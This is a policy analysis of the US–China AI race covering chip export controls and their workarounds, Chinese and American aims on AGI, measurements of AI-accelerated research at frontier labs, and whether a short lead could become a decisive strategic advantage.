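This approach uses a lot of electricity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment. That is about 30% of the estimated 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye estimate that the site has only about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, which suggests that it gets about a quarter as much computing from each watt.

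According to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026), China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap. But TIME reports that chips, not energy, are what currently hold China back. Cheap power makes inefficient chips less expensive to run, so China can tolerate some wasted electricity, but it does not make up for a shortage of chips.

China's plans for the next few years are large by its own standards. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) says that DeepSeek reportedly intends to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre, also in Inner Mongolia. According to specifications Huawei announced in 2025, each chip has about half the speed of an H100 in the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI. The site would therefore equal about 80,000 H100s, roughly a twentieth of the computing power OpenAI already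 had at the end of 2025.

Hart also reports that the 2030 target set by China's industry ministry, 9,800 exaflops for the whole country, comes with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. If the ministry measures computing power in the usual 16-bit arithmetic, the target equals about 10 million H100s, or half of what the world had at the end of 2025. The investment averages $106 billion a year, about a sixth of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

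### American controls since 2022

The United States first imposed broad limits on AI chips for China in October 2022. The rule covered chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and stopped Americans from helping China's most advanced chip factories. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections to stay within the limits. DeepSeek trained V3, the model that preceded its January 2025 breakthrough, on H800s that were legal to export when Nvidia introduced them.

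In October 2023, the Commerce Department closed this gap by replacing the test of connection speed with limits based on total processing power and processing power per unit of chip area. The A800 and H800 exceeded the new limits. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H100's processing speed but more memory and faster access to it. It was poorly suited to training large models but good at running them. Running models well became more valuable once developers began to build models that reason at length before answering.

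The Trump administration then reversed itself several times. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing speed and is more capable than the H100, which the original rule had banned.

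Supporters of strict chip controls wanted China to have as little compute as possible. Those who favoured sales thought Chinese developers would have less reason to help Huawei improve if they could buy good American chips. The controls changed too often to test either idea fairly.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to use these chips if it provides "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The rule also requires licences for sending the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It also makes it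 harder for a foundry to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, said the rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing limits through third countries. Unusually, BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

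### China's draft controls on its own technology

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

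Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the technologies on the draft list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). If officials apply the rules strictly, a Chinese developer that wants to run its best model in a foreign data centre could need an American licence for the chips and a Chinese one for the model. The proposal also suggests that Beijing thinks some of its AI is worth protecting, which it would have little reason to think if Chinese developers only copied American work.

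### Ways around the limits

Chinese developers have had three main ways to get more from American technology than the controls were meant to allow.

The first is smuggling, usually through intermediaries in other countries. Its scale is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the upper end of that range is well below the number of chips the largest American developers have.

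Renting chips abroad has been more important, and it was generally legal until a new rule in November 2026. The South China Morning Post estimated that China's computing power from foreign clouds in 2026 was equivalent to 1 million H100s, and expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The 2026 figure is about as much as Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, so under the controls Chinese developers had roughly twice as much compute as their own chips provided. The 2027 forecast came out three weeks before the new rule and is now probably much too high.

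Distillation needs no extra chips from the United States. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), the total would be about 32 billion. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so distillation can replace only a small part of the data, but that part can include the expensive data used in later training to teach a model to write code, use tools and reason through problems. Mowshowitz thinks K3 is "somewhat distilled" and finds it closer to the American models in this later training than in the initial training on huge amounts of text.

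It is harder to establish how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks the share is large, and adds that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. But American companies hold most of the evidence about the accounts involved, and outsiders cannot check it.

Test results offer some independent evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This would make sense if a distilled model learns mainly from its teacher's outputs, because American developers try to stop their public models from writing attacks. The explanation fits mathematics less well, since K3 is also far behind there even though American models answer mathematical questions freely. K3 may instead lack the full reasoning behind those answers, which American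 companies usually hide, or simply enough compute.

### Whether the controls work

Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI developers comes from the developers themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, unnamed sources told reporters in November 2026 that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to American chips overseas.

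Longer intervals between releases would increase the average lag even if each new Chinese model were as close to the frontier at release as before. A model replaced after six months is three months old on average during that time, and one replaced after a year is six months old, so Moonshot's average lag would grow by about three months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible lag of up to nine months, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes the American lead growing to nine months from between three and six. Both were written in late November, within two weeks of the rule taking effect, so these figures are expectations rather than measurements.

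Moonshot's warning is more credible because the company plans to go public in Hong Kong and would gain little from frightening investors. But unnamed sources may have their own reasons for talking, and a developer that hopes for more government support or domestic chips has a reason to stress the shortage.

That shortage reflects Chinese companies' smaller budgets as well as the controls. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an analysis of the position in 2025, tentatively estimates that sanctions made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that they spent about four times less on AI chips than American companies. Together, these figures imply that Chinese companies bought about 6.4 times less compute, but would have bought only about four times less at the same prices. Smaller budgets would then account for most of the gap. The split is uncertain, because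 companies may spend less when they are not allowed to buy the chips they want. Chan also blames both the controls and a lack of capital.

Beijing has also worsened the shortage by restricting imports of Nvidia's chips, and Hart reports that some buyers now avoid American chips even when licences are available. Beijing would have little reason to restrict imports if it expected compute to decide the contest within two years, but it might accept a few years of shortage to guarantee Huawei customers if it expected a longer contest.

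The main evidence against chip controls preserving the lead is that Chinese models stayed close to the frontier through four years of them. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of seven months since 2023, and the 2026 figures are, if anything, lower. Efficiency is part of the reason. Before releasing K3, Moonshot published a new way for each layer of a model to draw on the results of earlier layers, and found that it could match the performance of a standard design with 20% less training compute. This saving is useful but modest. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed in 2025, the saving equals about two months of progress. American developers can also use the published method.

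Nobody knows how large China's lag would have been without the controls, so a steady lag does not show that they failed. China might have caught up by 2025 if it had had unlimited Nvidia chips. Alternatively, the controls may have achieved little in the short term and given Huawei a protected market that would make it a stronger competitor in the 2030s. Both accounts fit the record so far. The record is also weak evidence about strict controls, since Chinese developers were using H800s, H20s and rented chips during this period.

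A better test therefore begins in November 2026. If compute is the main limit, the lag should grow once Chinese developers finish the training runs already under way and lose their rented chips. The first models to show this would probably appear in the second half of 2027. A lag of well over a year on tests with unpublished questions, together with longer intervals between releases, would be strong evidence that the controls work. If Chinese models instead stayed within about eight months of American ones while their developers relied mostly on domestic chips, it would be hard to argue that the controls preserve much of a lead in models, though they might still limit how many copies China could run.

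Two other changes could make the result hard to interpret. American companies and the government began to act against distillation at about the same time, so the gap could widen because Chinese companies lost access to the outputs of American models rather than to chips. Comparing Chinese companies with one another would help to distinguish these causes. If those that relied on rented American chips fell behind those with large supplies from Huawei, while all faced the same limits on distillation, chips would be the likelier cause. American developers might also slow down, as Amodei has urged, which would shrink the lag even if the controls were working. Analysts should therefore track how quickly Chinese models improve on a fixed set of tests, as well as how far behind they are.

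The long-term effect of the controls needs a different measure, Huawei's output of computing power relative to Nvidia's. If Nvidia's 25-fold advantage shrinks quickly while SMIC still has no EUV machines, the controls will have delayed China less than their supporters hoped, and the protected market they created may be part of the reason.

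## What China and the United States are each trying to build

The United States has more reason to deny China chips if China is trying to build superintelligence than if it mainly wants more productive factories. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives the usual account, in which Americans believe that the first country to reach superintelligence wins everything, while Chinese officials want AI throughout the economy in a form they can monitor and steer. But this mostly compares American companies with the Chinese government. Comparing government with government and company with company gives a different picture.

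### How analysts infer aims

Outsiders cannot observe a government's aims, so analysts infer them from official texts, spending, developers' statements and regulation. All four can mislead.

Official texts show the goals a government is willing to make public, and a government that was racing in secret would not announce it in a plan. Chinese plans are also broad enough for ministries, provinces and companies to find support in them for what they were already doing.

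Spending is harder to fake than stated goals, but it reflects what companies can buy as well as what they want. Chinese companies would probably buy more computing power if they had more money and Nvidia could sell to them freely. A data centre also looks much the same whether its owner hopes to build superintelligence or automate customer service.

Developers have commercial reasons to talk about AGI. The chief executive of Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, described its route to AGI in an interview just before the company went public. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that advertises itself as "all about bubbles". Qian advises people who ask whether China takes AGI seriously to first decide what they mean by AGI and whom they have in mind.

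Light regulation may mean that a government wants AI to develop quickly, or only that its legislators cannot agree. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on China's latest Five-Year Plan, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang describes "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology develop and step in once concrete risks appear. A government might regulate this way whether it was pursuing AGI or better chatbots.

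### One Chinese term, two translations

The Chinese phrase for AGI is 通用人工智能. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general" or "general-purpose", so the phrase can refer either to AI that matches human intelligence or to AI with many uses.

Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, prefers to translate 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI", because the Chinese words describe the range of a tool's uses, while American definitions of AGI usually refer to human-like intelligence. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks this was a safe reading in 2017 but no longer is. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions 通用人工智能 separately from "general-purpose large models", which would be odd if they meant the same thing. China's state news agency, Xinhua, also used the stronger translation when it reported in *China to advance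 smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) that the draft plan would "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". That is good evidence for the stronger reading, although the translator may only have used the standard English equivalent.

In May 2023, the city of Beijing published measures to promote 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence"), which analysts have interpreted differently. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, calls them the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. Chan, in the newsletter *High Capacity*, finds that they use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably and offer the usual support for computing, data, models and applications. Both readings have some basis, since the measures also call for new paths to AGI through robotics and brain-inspired systems.

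### Chinese official texts, 2017 to 2026

China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. According to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, the plan aimed for China to match its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. These are industrial goals, and Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the plan rarely mentions general systems. Johnson points to one research topic in the plan, the mathematical theory of 通用人工智能 (general artificial intelligence). In October 2018, Xi Jinping urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI, but Johnson acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI.

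The clearest statement from China's leaders came in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Politburo said that China should "attach importance to the development of artificial general intelligence" while preventing risks, as translated in The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023). This statement supports Johnson's argument better than the 2018 speech does, but Johnson's history omits it.

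The Politburo held another study session on AI on 25 April 2025. Johnson stresses Xi's call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". But Xinhua (2025) also reported that Xi wanted AI development to be "strongly oriented toward applications", and Helen Toner of Georgetown University observed in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session that the official summary mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence. According to Qian, however, Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed the meeting, thinks AGI requires a machine not only to process data but also to sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust. Qian takes the briefing as a sign that scientists interested in AGI are gaining influence.

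The current Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan. The LessWrong forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that AGI gets less than half a sentence in about 140 pages. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) still calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is true only if the phrase meant something weaker in 2017. The government's 2026 work report, published at the same time as the plan, does not mention AGI. Costigan infers that officials regard AGI as a worthwhile long-term research goal but not an urgent one.

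The state's more pressing concerns don't require AGI. They include youth unemployment of about 19% and a population that has shrunk for four straight years, which makes robots attractive. The armed forces want autonomous weapons and AI-assisted command. In September 2026, the head of China's spy agency, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could be used for "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten political security. Rules that make companies submit their systems for security assessments fit this worry about political control better than they fit a fear of superintelligence.

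### What Chinese developers want

Several Chinese developers are much more open about wanting AGI than their government is:

| Company | Leader | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | AGI, by way of mathematics and coding, natural language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text |
| Alibaba | Wu Yongming | Artificial superintelligence as the "ultimate goal", with AGI a certainty on the way |
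| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin | AGI, with much of its current effort going into coding agents |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Zhang Peng | AGI that improves by acting in the physical world and learning from the results |

American developers mostly expect AI to improve itself by writing code and doing AI research. Qian finds that many Chinese researchers expect it to need a body as well. In Zhang Peng's description, a company first builds a "brain" that understands language and images. To choose an action, the brain uses a *world model*, which predicts what each action would do. A robot carries out the chosen action, and the system learns from the difference between the predicted and actual results, then tries again.

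This approach would be slower than self-improvement in software, but it suits a country with many factories and too few chips. Qian suspects this fit is partly why it appeals to Chinese researchers. Not all Chinese labs favor it, however. DeepSeek shows little interest in robots, and Z.ai treats coding agents as central.

Chinese developers' work can also be closer to that of American companies than their descriptions suggest. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in 2025 that its system had found over 100 new neural network designs in two days and that it fed records of its agents' work back into training. Neither organisation described this as recursive self-improvement. Qian does not think they were hiding anything, since automating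 software work is useful whatever a company believes about AGI.

The state influences these companies mainly through money. Charles Sun, another contributor to the 2026 DigiChina forum, reports that the finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when public bodies compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese chips reportedly pay up to 50% less for electricity. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the government had finished the Five-Year Plan, because winning public contracts increasingly depended on supporting Chinese chips. These incentives reward companies for using Chinese hardware and finding customers, not for reaching AGI.

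Scientists also influence government policy. State-backed laboratories present their AGI research as a contribution to AI Plus, the national adoption programme. Some of their scientists' ideas, such as swarms of cooperating agents, have since appeared in the Five-Year Plan.

### Whether China is racing

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) examines China's aims in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026). Stokes considers four interpretations of the evidence and concludes that the truth is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities, but it does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley's, and it may never do so.

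The best case that China is racing doesn't rely on the word AGI. Johnson argues that the Communist Party pursues breakthroughs in frontier models and wide adoption together, and that each supports the other. China's government is building computing centres, demanding independence from foreign chips and calling for breakthroughs in basic theory. These are most of what it would need for a race, whatever it calls the aim. Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, add that leading state-funded institutes are exploring routes to AGI other than large language models. Counting only the chips used to train chatbots would miss this work.

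Almost any investment in AI would fit Johnson's argument, which weakens it. Johnson cites a 2023 competition in Anhui province that drew over 300 teams, but its title called it a competition for *applications* of general AI. Johnson also uses the Alibaba chief's remark about superintelligence as evidence of what the "Party-state" believes, although Alibaba has its own reasons to excite investors.

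The best argument that China is not racing is that Beijing has made choices that a government in a hurry would be unlikely to make. It has limited imports of Nvidia chips that China's leading developers want. It let Moonshot publish the weights of Kimi K3, which allowed any American company to study them, and state media celebrated the release. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents K3 as one member of the "China team". China also has no known national project that gathers the best researchers and chips in one place.

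*Full Stack*, a RAND report by Chan, Smith and colleagues, concludes that Chinese policymakers want to lead the world in AI by 2030 but are not focused on winning a race to AGI, although some companies are. Chan expresses the same view in a newsletter, a Brookings article and testimony to Congress, so these are not independent support for it. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* separately reaches a similar view based on the 2025 Politburo session.

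The evidence up to September 2026 fits best with a Chinese government that is interested in AGI but gives priority to adoption, and several Chinese companies that are trying to build AGI with fewer chips than their American rivals. This reading depends partly on the absence of evidence, and a secret project would leave little evidence. Limits on Nvidia imports are also compatible with a long race. Whether China is "racing" depends on whether "China" means the government or the companies.

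### The same tests applied to the United States

The official AI plans of the United States and China are more alike than the usual contrast between the two governments suggests. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the DigiChina forum, the economist Martin Chorzempa finds that both countries' plans treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, aim to speed up its development and adoption, and favour open models. They differ most on the role of the state. The American plan mainly removes regulations that the administration regards as obstacles, while the Chinese plan has the state build computing networks and reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

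Chinese readers can overinterpret American texts too. An article in China-US Focus treats President Trump's 2019 executive order on AI as part of a strategy to lead in AGI. But according to Transformer, senior officials became increasingly concerned about AGI only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. AGI then became a motive for policy under President Biden. The Wire China mentions reports that the chip controls were partly meant to secure an American lead in AGI.

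Rendall and colleagues report that Trump wrote in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This shows that he regards AI as a contest, but not what he means by winning, which could be building the first superintelligence, gaining the largest share of the world market or having the strongest army. The congressional commission that called for a Manhattan Project-like programme was much more specific about AGI, but it only advises Congress.

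Brookings cites a projection that American spending on AI computing infrastructure will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. Most of this spending is private, so it reflects companies' goals more than the government's. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes the leading American laboratories as betting that better hardware will give them transformative capabilities. If that bet failed, much of the hardware would still be useful for selling ordinary AI services.

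The developers' stated goals are clearer. In January 2026, Amodei expected an equivalent of AGI within one to two years. In February, Sam Altman called AGI "a near-term thing", and OpenAI hopes to have AI that can build its own successor in 2028. By September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI were all asking for more government oversight, which Trump resisted. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Companies risk little by asking for oversight that Congress seems unlikely to provide, so these requests are weaker evidence of a change of aim than a company's decision to slow its own work would be.

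### The proposed ban on superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Their definition covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Associated Press report *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, published in Fortune (2026). The first criterion needs more detail, since AI already exceeds human ability at some cognitive tasks.

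The bill would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying such systems, and some violations could carry sentences of up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

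The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress and will lapse if it does not pass before the term ends in January 2027. It is better evidence of a political dispute than of a change in national policy, and the dispute crosses party lines. A week before presenting the bill, Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser. Several possible presidential candidates also put forward AI policies that month, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Chinese analysts would miss this dispute if they read only the Action Plan and Trump's posts, just as American analysts would miss Alibaba's hopes for superintelligence if they read only the Five-Year Plan.

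### Signs that aims have changed

Analysts often name state-pooled computing power and secrecy as warnings that China has begun to race. Both already exist in mild forms that have other explanations, so the details matter:

| Evidence | What already happens in China | What would suggest a race to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Official wording | One line in a five-year plan about "exploring" AGI | A deadline or budget for AGI, or a place in the annual work report |
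| Pooled compute | A national network sends work to data centres with spare capacity | The state gives one or two laboratories most of the best chips for a training run |
| Secrecy | Some companies keep their best models closed so that they can charge for them | All the leading laboratories stop publishing models and research at about the same time |
| Chip imports | Beijing restricts purchases to help Huawei | Beijing lets leading laboratories buy every Nvidia chip they can get |

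The computing network is the easiest of these to misread. It is meant to use idle chips in the many data centres that local governments built without checking whether anyone needed them, as Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum. Frontier training needs thousands of closely linked chips, so a network of scattered sites is much better suited to running models for ordinary customers.

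A change could also begin inside a company without an announcement. Stokes recommends that the US government track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models, and Qian wants analysts to pay more attention to capabilities than to vocabulary. If MiniMax's agents moved from writing most of its code to choosing and running most of its experiments, that would be better evidence of a change than a speech about AGI.

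Signs that the US government was racing to build AGI would include officials directing how private laboratories use their computing power, classifying the laboratories' research, or using emergency powers to give one AGI project priority for chips and electricity. A law requiring federal approval before companies could deploy their most advanced models would be evidence against such a race, especially if the president enforced it against the leading American company.

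## Whether a lead would bring dominance or provoke the rival to prevent it

Those who favour a decisive American lead expect the winner of a race to AGI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a strict definition of that term: a country has such an advantage if it can get the outcomes it wants in every area of power and can keep doing so indefinitely. To get there from a lead in AI, a country has to pass through five steps:

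1. It has better models than its rivals.
2. Those models speed up its AI research.
3. Faster research widens its lead.
4. It turns the wider lead into military or economic power.
5. Its rivals cannot respond in time, whether by catching up, deterring it or stopping it.

The United States has already taken the first step, with a lead of some months. The others are much less certain.

### Measurements of faster AI research

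OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released figures on AI's part in their research in the autumn of 2026, but they measured different things.

OpenAI mostly measured how much its researchers use AI and how often the AI succeeds. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. The company judged that it now had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

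A second OpenAI report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), found that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because researchers will spend more of their time on whatever AI does worst, and because computing power limits how many ideas they can test.

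Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an automation index to measure how much of the company's development work AI does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the index in detail. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had its model Claude study how staff carried them out. A separate Claude model graded each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of it with full autonomy. Claude may be a poor judge of its own contribution. The index is also weak evidence about speed, because researchers might hand over a quarter of their tasks and still wait as long for their experiments to finish.

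The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

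The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative, so outsiders have to take some of the estimate on trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could still see a single jump, when Mythos appeared, and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make the single-jump explanation much harder to defend.

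Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its AI progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, October 2026). In late November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The two statements may be compatible, because Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors rather than AI that does so alone. Such help could be substantial and still leave the pace unchanged if each improvement is harder to find than the last and AI only offsets the added difficulty.

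AI had therefore probably sped up progress at Anthropic by October 2026, perhaps twofold, but had not visibly done so at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's figures fit either result.

A doubling would imply a much larger change in what researchers can do. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's estimate. (Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.) Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally and only the algorithms speed up, algorithms must improve three times as fast for models to improve twice as fast overall, since the average of 1 and 3 is 2. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

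Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally, so that progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would then require four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. This is close to Cotra's estimate but supports it only mildly at best, because people are often bad at judging how much their tools help them.

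### What a seven-month lead would be worth

Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and its newest model makes its research five times faster. The rival carries on at the old pace and needs seven months to build an equally good model. In that time, the leader makes progress that would have taken 7 × 5 = 35 months at the old pace, so its lead grows from seven months to almost three years.

The leader's lead in calendar time, however, has not grown. Once the rival has an equivalent model, its research is also five times faster, and it can cover those 35 months of progress in seven. If it follows the same path as the leader, it stays seven months behind even if both keep accelerating, although the difference in capability grows. To dominate, the leader would have to use its better AI to do something irreversible within about seven months, or find a way to hold the rival back.

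Even the advantage of 35 months shrinks quickly under less favourable assumptions:

| Change to the example | Leader's advantage after seven months, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| The rival recovers half of the leader's new progress through published research and distillation | 17.5 |
| Half of all research time goes to experiments that AI cannot speed up | About 12 |
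| The rival steals the leader's model after four months, then works at twice the old pace | 9 |

If the rival steals the leader's model, it does so when the leader has made 20 months of progress. The rival has fewer chips to run the model on, so it adds only six months of progress in the remaining three months, while the leader reaches 35 months of progress.

A lead could realistically be lost to theft. A chapter in Perry World House's collection on the AGI race cites a 2024 RAND study that found frontier companies were years away from reliably protecting themselves against the most capable state hackers. The chapter concludes that other countries will by default stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by their compute for adapting and running stolen models. CNAS advises the US government to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first, which would be pointless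 if a lead were safe from theft.

How much experiments would slow research is harder to judge. If half of research time goes to experiments that AI cannot shorten, even infinitely fast researchers could at most double the pace of research, and the leader's advantage would never exceed 14 months. Cotra's model has no such ceiling, because it assumes that more thinking can always replace some experiments. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

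A shortage of compute for experiments would slow the leader, but it would slow a rival with fewer chips even more. The shortage is therefore a good reason to doubt that there would be a sudden leap, but it gives little reason to doubt that an American lead would last.

### Turning better AI into power

A country with far better AI still has to turn it into something that changes what other countries do. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS study *Superpowers and AGI*, argues that this would not happen automatically. AGI would have to carry out specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and in some cases the conversion might not work at all. Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could add to a country's power or reduce it:

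- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- more control over the world's information;
- new military capabilities;
- misalignment or loss of control on a large scale;
- political effects that follow from the others.

Faster growth takes years to produce a dominant lead. Situational Awareness suggests that the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year once robots do most work, and would far outstrip its rivals within a decade. If the leader grew by 30% a year and its rival by 3%, the leader's economy would grow about tenfold relative to the rival's in ten years, but only about 15% in seven months. RAND researchers distinguish a temporary head start from a *decisive economic advantage*, an early AGI lead that becomes lasting and self-reinforcing. By this arithmetic, a lead of months would be a temporary head start unless something then kept the rival's growth below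 the leader's for years.

Control over information has limits too. Persuasive AI could help a government influence foreign publics, but only if it can reach them, and China already blocks American models and many foreign websites. AI would also help small groups spread distrust inside the leading country, which the political scientist James Fearon considers one of the more worrying effects of AGI.

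Military power depends on factories and organisations as well as designs. Fearon imagines an AGI that works out how to make swarms of drones fight extremely well. Someone still has to build the production lines and settle thousands of small questions about how the armed forces will use the drones. People in different parts of those organisations want different things and know things that others don't, and a clever design does not resolve their disagreements. This objection, like Ding's about slow adoption, is weaker for hacking. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* accepts that a "wonder weapon" would give its owner a significant advantage in war, but argues that powerful states would still find it hard to turn military strength into the political results they want.

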